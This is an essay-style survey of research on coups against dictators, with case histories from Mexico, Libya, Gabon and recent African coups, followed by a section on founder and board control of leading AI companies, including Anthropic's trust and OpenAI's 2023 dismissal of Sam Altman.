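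Very few policies would pass such a test. If a party halved the yearly risk from 4.2 to 2.1 per cent, the 2.1-point reduction would still count as negligible. In the main model, parties lower the chance of a reshuffling attempt by 2 points, which Kim and Sudduth call substantively meaningful. An equal fall in the chance of a regime-change attempt would be well below their threshold.

In the main estimate, the odds of a regime-change attempt are about 19 per cent lower with a support party, but the 95 per cent range runs from 45 per cent lower to 20 per cent higher. The data therefore rule out near-total protection, but a support party may still provide a useful amount.

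It is still reasonable to think that parties work better against reshuffling coups than against regime-change coups. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the gap between them is about twice what we would expect by chance, given its margin of error. The idea also fits the power-sharing argument, since the plotters of regime-change coups are often middle-ranking officers or officers posted far from the capital, who have no seat on a party committee.

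Kim and Sudduth also argue that parties have two opposite effects on these outsiders. A party can mobilise crowds and militias against a coup, which should discourage plotters, but it also widens the gap between those who share its benefits and those who do not. They expect the two effects to cancel out, but their data do not measure them separately, and there is no obvious reason for them to be equal in size. Parties with local branches should be especially good at mobilising people, and the estimates for them are below 1 but too imprecise to be conclusive.

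The total risk of a coup matters more to a dictator than the type of coup. If a party lowers the yearly chance of a reshuffling attempt from 3.9 to 1.9 per cent and leaves the chance of a regime-change attempt at about 4.2 per cent, his overall risk falls by roughly a quarter. Similarly, when Kim and Sudduth combined all coup attempts, the odds were about 30 per cent lower with a support party. A legislature had no significant effect on the combined total.

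### Rules about succession

Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein argue in *Countering Coups* (2017) that another institution, rules that settle in advance who will succeed a dictator, reduces the risk of coups. Ambitious insiders have less reason to seize power early if they know how the next leader will be chosen. But the rules could also create a new danger, since a named successor gains if the leader leaves early. Kim and Sudduth cite Frantz and Stein for the estimate that coups account for about a third of all dictators' exits. Svolik's figure of two-thirds is higher because it leaves out leaders who left office by constitutional means.

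### Failed coups help dictators gather power

Coup attempts may also affect how much personal power a dictator holds. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, tracks the personalism scores of dictators after they survived a coup attempt. The data cover 139 failed coups in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010.

A dictator's score rises by 0.009 on average in a year without a coup attempt, and by 0.06 when he survives one. The scores do not seem to have been climbing before the attempt. In the model's predictions, the average score falls slightly in the three years before a failed coup, then rises from about 0.37 to 0.50 within two years after it.

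Timoneda and colleagues give several reasons why a dictator can gain power after a failed coup. The attempt forces officers and officials to choose sides, so the dictator learns who his enemies are and can remove them. Insiders who stayed loyal have just seen how easily a rival faction could have displaced them, and may accept a stronger leader to keep their positions. The ruling coalition also restrains the leader mainly through the threat of a coup, which is less frightening just after one has failed.

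Sierra Leone in 1971 is one of their examples. In March, soldiers attacked the residence of Prime Minister Siaka Stevens, and Brigadier John Bangura, the head of the army, took charge of the coup. Stevens went into hiding. The coup collapsed after another senior officer, Sam King, denounced it in a broadcast and other commanders arrested Bangura.

Stevens then quickly signed a defence pact with Guinea, which sent soldiers to protect him, and put a loyal officer from his own ethnic group in charge of the army. Eleven days after the coup attempt, he proposed a new paramilitary force. Later in April, parliament approved a constitution, and he soon had it amended to make himself executive president. He stayed in power until 1985, when he handed power to the officer he had put in charge of the army.

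The table shows how far scores rose in four of the cases that Timoneda and colleagues describe.

| Leader and year of the failed coup | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Houari Boumédiène, Algeria, 1967 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Siaka Stevens, Sierra Leone, 1971 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, Iraq, 1973 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Mathieu Kérékou, Benin, 1975 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

By comparison, Vladimir Putin's score rose from 0.54 to 0.61 over the 2000s, without a failed coup. The increases in the four cases were unusually large, so the average of 0.06 is a better guide to what usually happens.

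Most of the immediate increase is in the leader's control of the security forces. The effect on the party and civilian government is smaller and not statistically significant. Purges are one of the eight items in the score, so a dictator who arrests the plotters will raise his score almost automatically. When Timoneda and colleagues removed purges from the security items to check for this, the increase was somewhat smaller but still statistically significant.

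They also tried to estimate what would have happened without the failed coup, using a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other leaders whose scores had followed a similar path beforehand. They compared 23 leaders who survived a coup attempt with a control group drawn from 39 leaders who fell to a successful coup and had not survived an earlier one. A year after the attempt, the survivors' average score was 0.06 higher than the control group's.

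The choice of control group depends on the idea that luck often decides whether a coup succeeds, so leaders who survive and leaders who fall start out with similar risks. But every leader in the control group eventually lost power to a coup. Some may have fallen because they were bad at concentrating power, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of surviving an attempt.

Two other checks support this interpretation. Higher scores followed failed coups but did not precede them, and neither failed assassination attempts nor the start of a civil war led to a similar jump. If dictators were using any violent event as an excuse to take more power, those events should have had a similar effect. However, the effect of a failed coup is weaker in the long run, and some long-run estimates are not statistically significant.

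### How this distorts simple comparisons

Failed coups increase a dictator's personal power, so a researcher who finds more coup attempts in highly personalist regimes cannot assume that personal rule caused them. Suppose 100 dictators rule coup-prone countries, where the yearly chance of a failed attempt is 5 per cent, and 100 rule calmer countries, where it is 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that personal power has no effect on these risks, but every dictator who survives an attempt ends up with a high personalism score.

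After ten years, about 40 dictators in the coup-prone countries and 5 in the calmer ones will have high scores. The high scorers' average risk of a further attempt is about 4.5 per cent a year, compared with 2.2 per cent for dictators with low scores, so personal rule seems to double the risk even though it has no effect on it.

The error can also go the other way. Just after a failed coup, the dictator is on guard and the plotters are dead, in prison or abroad. His score is rising while his coup risk is temporarily low. A researcher studying those years would attribute all of his safety to his personal power, when part of it came from the plotters' defeat. Sudduth's argument that dictators purge when their rivals are weak implies the same bias.

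Time in office adds to the problem. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda find that personalism rises fastest in a leader's first years and slows after about twenty. But dictators last less than nine years on average, and half are gone by their fifth year. Long-serving leaders are therefore overrepresented among those with the highest personalism scores, and they may have survived because they were more skilful or luckier than the rest.

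Comparisons across decades can also mislead. Average personalism rose fairly steadily between 1950 and 2010, while coup attempts became less common. These trends alone don't show that personalist rule prevents coups, because the decline may have had other causes, such as rising incomes or the end of the Cold War.

A better study would compare each leader with himself, use his score from before any attempt, and allow for the time since the last attempt. Even this would not fully separate cause from effect, since a dictator who hears of a plot may take more power for himself before the plotters act. Failed coups could also partly account for the stages that Chin and colleagues describe. If a reshuffling coup fails, the leader's score rises and many of the insiders who might have tried again are gone, so the next attempt is more likely to come from outside the ruling coalition.

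For these reasons, the evidence that personal power changes the type of threat is stronger than the evidence that it raises or lowers the total threat.

### The danger from the leader

All of these studies measure the danger to the leader, but many of the steps that protect him make him more dangerous to everyone else. A guard that answers only to the president can stop a coup, but it can also enforce an order that a court has declared illegal. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite research linking personalist rule to more violent repression, more wars and a greater chance that the state will fail when the regime collapses. A fall in coup risk may therefore mean only that nobody can restrain the leader any longer.

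Self-coups are the clearest sign of this danger, and standard coup data leave them out. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) combines eight existing data sets with new research and lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, about two a year. Powell and Thyne list 491 coup attempts over almost the same period, so self-coups are less common than attempts to remove the leader, but not rare.

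The number of self-coups depends heavily on the definition. Goldsmith found another 90 events that met some but not all of the criteria, and including them would raise the total by about 60 per cent. Scholars even disagree about where and when self-coups have taken place.

Goldsmith counts as self-coups only rapid moves by a sitting leader to keep or extend power illegitimately. A leader can reach much the same position slowly, through a series of appointments and partly legal rule changes. Researchers call this an incumbent takeover, and it overlaps only partly with a self-coup.

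The number of self-coups is a poor measure of how much power leaders have taken. A self-coup is most useful to a leader whom a legislature or court can still stop. A dictator who already controls both doesn't need one, so a highly personalist regime could have no self-coups and still have the least restrained leader.

Self-coups can also fail, and the outcome depends largely on whether the military and police support the leader. In Peru in 1992, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress with the support of the armed forces and ruled for another eight years. When President Pedro Castillo tried to dissolve Congress in December 2022, the army and police refused to back him. Congress removed him within hours, and the police arrested him.

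Zhu found that leaders who extended their rule through a self-coup stayed in power longer than leaders who had come to power in an ordinary coup. This does not prove that a self-coup makes a leader safer, because a leader usually needs firm control of the army and the government to carry one out.

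## Case histories of regimes that fell and regimes that held

*Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists 78 successful coups against dictatorships between 1970 and 2006. Three took place in Guinea-Bissau and none in Mexico or Libya. Mexico's ruling party and Libya's dictator avoided successful coups for decades by nearly opposite methods.

### Mexico's six-year presidents

In 1928 an assassin killed Mexico's president-elect, Álvaro Obregón. The next year Plutarco Elías Calles, who had just left the presidency, founded a party so that the generals and regional bosses who had won the revolution could divide offices among themselves without fighting. A group of generals still rebelled in 1929, and the regional strongman Saturnino Cedillo rebelled in 1938, but both rebellions failed. The party took the name Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) in 1946 and ruled Mexico until 2000.

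Calles kept controlling politics from behind the scenes until President Lázaro Cárdenas sent him into exile in 1936. Cárdenas then left office on schedule in 1940, and every later PRI president also left after a single six-year term. The army lost its separate section in the party in 1940, and from 1946 all presidents were civilians.

Political scientists usually class Mexico as a party-based regime, but its presidents had great personal power. Each one in effect picked his successor, and the party's committees seldom refused him anything. But he could not stay in office after his term ended. Magaloni argues that this gave ministers who missed the presidency a reason to wait for another chance. Mexico fits less well with Kim and Sudduth's finding that independent party committees give the most protection against coups, because its committees had little independence from the sitting president.

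In 1987 Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the former president's son, broke with the PRI, and the following year he ran against it. The government declared the PRI candidate the winner after a count that many Mexicans thought fraudulent. Cárdenas led protests and founded a new party but did not appeal to the army. By then Mexico held contested but unfair elections, which would make it a mixed regime by most definitions, and it still had no coup.

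The party may not be the only reason the regime held. The failed rebellions had removed many ambitious generals before the system stabilized, the army was small, and the economy grew quickly for decades. Mexico's history fits Magaloni's theory, but we cannot use it to separate the party's effect from the effects of these other conditions.

### Libya under Gaddafi

In September 1969 young officers led by Muammar Gaddafi overthrew King Idris of Libya while he was abroad. Idris had built up a separate security force to balance the army, but it barely resisted.

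According to Timoneda and colleagues, Gaddafi at first chaired a council of 12 officers whose membership hardly changed until the mid-1970s. He gave the post of prime minister to a colleague in 1972 and gave up his remaining administrative duties in 1974. He still commanded the armed forces but seemed to be losing power.

In 1975 a faction of the council and several army officers attempted a coup and failed. Gaddafi reduced the council to five members and abolished it in 1977. He stopped selecting soldiers for professional ability and put members of his tribe, and later his family, into sensitive posts. An air force unit still attempted a coup at Tobruk in August 1980, and he needed the help of East German military advisers to defeat it. He then armed "revolutionary committees" and created several overlapping paramilitary forces, including a brigade under one of his sons. After another failed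 coup in October 1993, he relied only on a special guard for protection.

Geddes and colleagues cite Gaddafi's Libya as a dictatorship in which the leader had wide personal discretion. This is accurate for most of his rule, but other officers could still restrain him during the first six years. A researcher who labels Libya personalist from 1969 onward will count the 1975 coup attempt as one against a personalist regime, although the plotters belonged to something closer to a junta. Their failure helped Gaddafi turn it into a personalist regime. Libya is an extreme example of the rise in personal power that tends to follow a failed coup.

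Later plotters also came from further outside the core of Gaddafi's regime. The plotters of 1975 included members of the ruling council, while those of 1993 included members of the Warfalla, an allied tribe with less power than Gaddafi's own. This matches the shift from reshuffling coups to regime-change coups that Chin and colleagues describe. However, *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* treats the Warfalla as junior partners and normally classes coup attempts by junior partners as regime change, so the pattern partly follows from its coding rules.

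Protests against Gaddafi in February 2011 grew into a civil war. Parts of the army joined the rebels, a NATO-led coalition bombed his forces, and rebel fighters killed him in October. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of personalist dictators face exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of party-based regimes. A ruler who expects such an end has little reason to negotiate his departure. Gaddafi fits Svolik's idea of an established dictator, whose allies can no longer credibly threaten him. The lack of a successful coup did not make his regime stable, and it left Libyans with no obvious way to replace him short of war.

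### Gabon and the palace guard

The Bongo family governed Gabon from 1967 until the 2023 coup, first under Omar Bongo and then, after his death in 2009, under his son Ali. They had a dominant party, a legislature, oil money and a well-equipped Republican Guard. A researcher could reasonably classify Gabon under their rule as party-based, personalist or mixed. V-Dem (2025) moved it from electoral autocracy to closed autocracy only in 2024, the year after the coup.

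In January 2019, while Ali Bongo was in Morocco recovering from a stroke, a lieutenant in the guard and a few other soldiers seized the state radio station and called for an uprising. Security forces stopped them within hours. On 30 August 2023, just after the electoral authority declared that Bongo had won a third term, officers announced on television that they had annulled the election. General Brice Oligui Nguema, the commander of the guard, led them, and no other force defended the president.

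The difference between the two outcomes fits the findings of *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021). The paper examines 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, separating those led by officers inside the political elite from those led by officers outside it. Insiders were much more likely to succeed. Their successful coups also tended to preserve autocratic rule, while successful coups by outsiders more often brought down the regime. The paper classifies officers by political position as well as rank, so it counts Colonel Nasser as an outsider in Egypt's 1952 coup but as an insider in 1954, when he was a member of the junta. The head of a republican guard is an insider by this definition, so Oligui Nguema counts as one, unlike the lieutenant of 2019.

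It is harder to say whether the 2023 coup changed the regime. It ended the rule of a family that had passed the presidency from father to son, but Oligui Nguema had served both Bongos and is reportedly Ali's cousin, so it may have been only a reshuffle. In April 2025 he won a presidential election with more than 90 per cent of the vote. Gabon then made the largest gain of any country in the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index for 2025, according to Democracy Without Borders, although an insider from the old regime was still in charge.

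In allAfrica's *Coups in Africa*, Ernest Harsch, a researcher at Columbia University, compares Gabon with Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger. He argues that disappointment with elected governments helped officers seize power with some public support. In Gabon, Mali and Guinea, many people thought the government had rigged elections or broken term limits.

Gabon's neighbour Cameroon is a useful check on this argument because it had a personalist ruler, a disputed election and a disloyal guard, but no successful coup. Paul Biya became president in 1982 and was still in office more than forty years later, and scholars usually class his rule as personalist. Part of his Republican Guard tried to overthrow him in April 1984, but loyal army units defeated it. His opponents said he stole the 1992 election, but no coup followed. One difference from Gabon is that other army units were willing and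 able to fight the guard in 1984.

Bodyguards can protect a leader from the rest of the army while making him more dependent on their commander. In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tiani had led the presidential guard for twelve years when he deposed President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023, a month before the coup in Gabon.

### Coups and attempts in 2025 and 2026

The table lists four later events with each country's latest V-Dem rating in the 2025 report. For the three events in 2025, the rating is from 2024.

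| Event | V-Dem rating for 2024 | Who moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar, October 2025 | Electoral autocracy | A specialised army unit, during mass protests | The president fled and the unit's head replaced him |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | Electoral autocracy | Officers including the head of the president's military office | The officers took power and stopped the announcement of election results |
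| Benin, December 2025 | Electoral autocracy, near the threshold for democracy | A group of soldiers | Failed |
| Niger, August 2026 | Closed autocracy | Young soldiers from the front line | Failed |

Protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar in September 2025. Soldiers from CAPSAT, the army's personnel and technical corps, refused to act against the protesters and joined them. The unit's head, Michael Randrianirina, took power on 14 October, and President Andry Rajoelina fled. Randrianirina was sworn in on 17 October and promised a transition of at most two years, according to *The State of the World's Human Rights; Madagascar 2025*.

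This resembles Geddes's coordination game, in which most officers follow whichever side they expect to win. Once one unit had openly changed sides and Rajoelina's other forces had not stopped it, soldiers had little reason to fight for him. The country's past may also have mattered. Rajoelina had come to power in a military-backed coup in 2009 (Freedom House, *Madagascar*, 2016), and CAPSAT had supported him then.

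Regime type does not explain why Madagascar's government fell when it did, in October 2025. Freedom House's *Madagascar* gives the country 55 out of 100 before the coup and describes flawed elections and an opposition boycott. The country scored 56 in the 2016 report and had been in the middle of the scale for about a decade.

In Guinea-Bissau, the officers may not have been acting against the president. The Standard's *Africa coups* identifies the officer who announced the takeover as the head of the presidential military office. allAfrica's *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (2026) reports that President Umaro Sissoco Embaló had announced his own overthrow, and that his opponents suspected him of arranging it to avoid losing the election. Embaló has always denied this.

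If his opponents are right, the event was closer to a self-coup than to a coup. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* marks a failed attempt as possibly staged if the only evidence for it comes from the leader and his opponents accuse him of organising it, but it has no similar mark for a successful coup.

Later events weakened the suspicion without disproving it. A new constitution greatly strengthened the presidency, which seemed to prepare for Embaló's return. But when he announced in the autumn of 2026 that he would run again, the authorities said conditions were not safe and began removing his allies from the army, the government and the civil service. They had promised elections for 6 December 2026 and have now postponed them indefinitely. Even if Embaló made a deal with the officers, he could not force them to keep it once they held power, which is Magaloni's problem of credible promises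 with the roles reversed.

On 7 December 2025, soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri appeared on Benin's state television and said they had removed President Patrice Talon. Loyal troops resisted, and Nigeria sent aircraft and soldiers at the government's request. A public announcement like this can persuade other officers to join a coup, but the plotters controlled too little of the army to make success look certain.

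The mutiny in Niger began among soldiers who had been fighting jihadist groups. Moussa Traoure's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (allAfrica, 2026) contrasts the presidential guard, which had the best equipment and safest postings, with regular units that were losing men at the front. The threat of punishment for a failed coup deters soldiers less when they already expect to die in badly supplied outposts. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) cites a security source who said that the guard drove the attackers back from the palace. Asadu reports that the mutineers outnumbered the guard at the air base and held out until Russian forces intervened on the ground and from the air.

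Tiani's guard did not prevent the mutiny or the grievances behind it, and arguably made the grievances worse. Traoure points out that a ruler can bargain with discontented generals or replace them, but that replacing them does not supply soldiers who lack ammunition.

Foreign forces helped save the governments of Benin and Niger, as East German advisers had helped Gaddafi in 1980. A coup's chance of success therefore depends partly on the government's allies, which labels such as "personalist" or "electoral autocracy" do not describe.

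### What case histories cannot show

Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin are included here because each had a coup or a coup attempt. V-Dem counted 56 electoral autocracies in 2024, so these three were about 5 per cent of the total. That is higher than the recent average for all countries, under 2 per cent a year, but three events are too few to establish a difference. Harsch's comparison also includes only countries that had coups, five in all. To learn whether rigged elections raise the risk, he would also need to count rigged elections that were not followed by a coup, such as those in Mexico.

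The same problem affects explanations of individual motives. Premium Times' *How Alleged Coup Leader's Hidden Motivation Led Him Into Arrest Trap* (2026) reports that Colonel Mohammed Ma'aji, the alleged leader of a 2025 plot in Nigeria, had twice failed to win promotion to brigadier general. His case is only weak evidence that promotions secure loyalty, because every army passes over many colonels and very few of them plot. Ma'aji also complained of insecurity and poor conditions for soldiers. The authorities arrested the alleged plotters before they could act, so the case does not count as a coup attempt in the Powell and Thyne data.

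Regime labels can also change after the event. In its 2025 report, V-Dem classed Nigeria as an electoral democracy for 2024, though close to the threshold. Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem's next assessment showed Nigeria improving from electoral autocracy to electoral democracy in 2025, which implies that V-Dem had lowered its rating for 2024. An author could therefore cite whichever 2024 rating supported their view of whether autocracies are prone to plots.

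Even when scholars agree on a regime's type, its history can support rival conclusions. Libya had at least three failed coups and no successful one in Gaddafi's 42 years in power, which could suggest either that personalist regimes are prone to coups or that personalist rulers are hard to remove. If Gabon's presidential guard had stayed loyal in 2023, scholars could have attributed the regime's survival to the ruling party, the legislature or the Bongos' control of the army.

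Case histories are better than statistical studies for checking whether events happened in the order a theory requires. Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell found in an earlier statistical study that a failed coup roughly doubles a dictatorship's chance of becoming democratic within three years. In *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019) reexamined the 13 transitions behind that result. Six also followed a recent successful coup, and in another five the leader had lost power in some other way, which left only Zambia and Madagascar. In Madagascar, the transition had apparently begun before the failed coup of 1992, and later reports suggested that the attackers were not from inside the state.

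Powell and colleagues conclude that a failed coup usually pushes a country further along the path it was already on. Their case studies give good reason to doubt the earlier finding, but they concentrate on countries that became democratic. Kenya after its failed coup of 1982 is their example of a country that moved the other way, and one case cannot show how often failed coups have that result.

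## Who controls the leading AI companies

A company's board of directors normally has the legal power to remove the chief executive, and shareholders normally elect the board. A founder who holds most of the shareholders' votes can therefore replace any board that turns against him. A founder with few votes can still be hard to remove if the staff and the main investor prefer him to the board, as OpenAI's directors learned in November 2023. Both cases are forms of founder control, which is a founder's power to direct a company and stay in office through votes, board seats or personal authority.

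### Founders with extra votes

Many technology founders hold shares with ten votes each, while the public's shares have one. If a founder owns a fraction f of the company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one-vote shares, then

founder's share of the votes = 10f / (1 + 9f)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs only a little over 9 per cent of the stock for a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, owned about 13.5 per cent of the company in 2025. At ten votes a share, that stake would carry 61 per cent of the votes, which is about what he had.

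Zuckerberg can elect every Meta director. The board could still vote to dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace the directors and have the new ones reappoint him.

In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock and keep control. A committee of directors negotiated the terms with him and approved the plan. Shareholders sued, and court papers showed that one committee member, Marc Andreessen, had texted Zuckerberg advice during the negotiations. The company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial, under pressure from outside shareholders and a court rather than from the committee.

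Elon Musk has even firmer control of xAI, which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), he held 85.1 per cent of SpaceX's votes before it sold shares to the public in June 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the registration document it filed before the sale, warned investors that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes.

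In a letter to SpaceX, CII (2026), a council of institutional investors, objected to a rule that lets holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect 51 per cent of the directors as long as a single Class B share exists. Musk could therefore fall below half of SpaceX's votes and still choose most of its directors, provided he kept most of the Class B shares. At Meta, by contrast, Zuckerberg would lose control of the board if he sold enough stock to fall below half of the votes.

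The other rule is that only a vote of the Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out that boards of companies with two classes of shares usually keep the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive. SpaceX's board lacks that authority. Before the filing, overseers of large investment funds complained in a letter that Musk could be fired only if he voted against himself (Fortune, 2026).

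### Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Each has about a quarter, so they control the board only when they agree. They gave up their executive posts in 2019 but remain directors. The board appoints Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and can dismiss him.

Founder control at Google belongs to the parent company's founders. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and runs Google DeepMind, works under Pichai and has no special voting rights. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

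Microsoft has one class of voting shares, and no shareholder comes close to a majority. Shareholders elect the directors every year, and the directors can dismiss Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive. Nadella is not a founder, and Bill Gates, a co-founder, left the board in 2020.

Much less is public about DeepSeek, a private Chinese company that Liang Wenfeng founded and funded through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Press reports in early 2025, based on Chinese company records, put his stake at about 84 per cent. An owner with a stake that large can normally choose the directors and managers. DeepSeek does not have to publish anything like an S-1, so outsiders cannot easily check whether he has made side agreements with other investors.

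A large stake gives a Chinese founder less security than it gives an American founder, because the Chinese state can intervene. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose named in its charter.

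The balancing duty is loose. A court will accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose something a person of sound judgement could have approved. Only shareholders, not customers or the general public, can sue to enforce the duty, and they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

Benefit corporation status affects what directors may consider, but not who appoints them. A company can also drop the status, as xAI did in 2024, a year after Musk founded it as a benefit corporation.

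### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company decided that being a benefit corporation was not enough. The law allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust with five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, and gave it a special share that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The trustees choose their own successors.

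According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. According to Anthropic, the trust used this power in April 2026 to appoint Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board.

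By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats, four of them for directors chosen by the trust. One of the four was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), so the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats, which is not a majority. The others belonged to Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive breaks ties, according to loops, but it is unclear whether he could do so in a vote on his own dismissal.

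### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders gained extra voting power when the company went public. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the company's leaders had never had extra votes, and that the aim was to protect them from outside shareholders. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic 2026).

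According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, its founders jointly own a company that holds one Class F share. This share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust still elects and can remove a majority of the board.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' share, and that the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. By his figures, each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which together make up roughly 10 per cent of the company.

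No founder controls the Class F share alone. With seven founders, four have to agree on how to vote it. If they cannot, its votes split in the same proportion as those of the public shareholders. For example, if the public votes 70 to 30 in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes also split 70 to 30, and the public in effect decides. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the joint company for 90 days.

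Anthropic's trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, and act mainly through the directors they choose (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If those directors filled all their seats and agreed, they could dismiss Dario Amodei. The founders' 50.1 per cent would not entitle them to vote on his dismissal.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which may give the founders another way to win. Employees other than the founders hold their own class of shares, which votes only on certain matters. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the trust worked badly. Outsiders cannot check all the details because the trust agreement is not public.

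If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can restrain the founders unless the staff back the founders. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to gain power as founders leave, and thinks its members are better suited to general oversight than to AI safety. Lichtenberg lists four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

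### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of both. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board. Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, had no special votes. A majority of the directors could dismiss him and add or remove directors.

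OpenAI's board had six directors in November 2023. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outsiders. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them.

Sutskever described the preparations under oath in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly to Altman. At the request of outside directors, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

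Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati's account of some events without checking it with the people involved.

Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also said that he had tried to push her off the board after she published a paper he disliked. Altman had said in March 2024 that he believed a former director was harming OpenAI, but that he should have handled the matter with more grace.

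On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples, and they named Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

The directors had the legal power to do this, so it was not a coup in the sense used for states, though many journalists called it one.

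### How the dismissal collapsed

Altman's allies and investors pressed for his return over the weekend. The directors refused and on Sunday night replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, former head of the video site Twitch. Sutskever also testified that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of the combined company, but the two companies did not merge.

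Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. On Monday, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the board's actions. Microsoft said it would have jobs for all of them.

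OpenAI's board still had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it could not make anyone work for that person. Microsoft supplied the company's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so it could plausibly have rebuilt OpenAI internally. The directors risked being left in charge of a company with no staff.

The employees faced a choice like that of officers in Geddes's coordination game. An employee who expected everyone else to leave had little reason to stay. The Microsoft offer made leaving safe, and each new signature made it more likely that the rest would go. Like many failed plotters, Sutskever had misjudged what other people would do. He testified that he had not expected employees to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

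Employees may have signed the petition for reasons other than loyalty to Altman. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. The directors had also given the staff almost no reason to support them. Toner later said that employees thought they had to choose between Altman's return and the company's destruction, and that some were afraid to oppose him. The petition was signed in public, so it cannot show how many signatories felt that way.

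Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal under which Altman would return as chief executive and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. The directors won some concessions. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a board seat at that point, and Altman agreed to an independent investigation.

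The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot tell how the investigators weighed Sutskever's memo. Altman rejoined the board the same month, along with three new directors.

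### OpenAI's new legal structure

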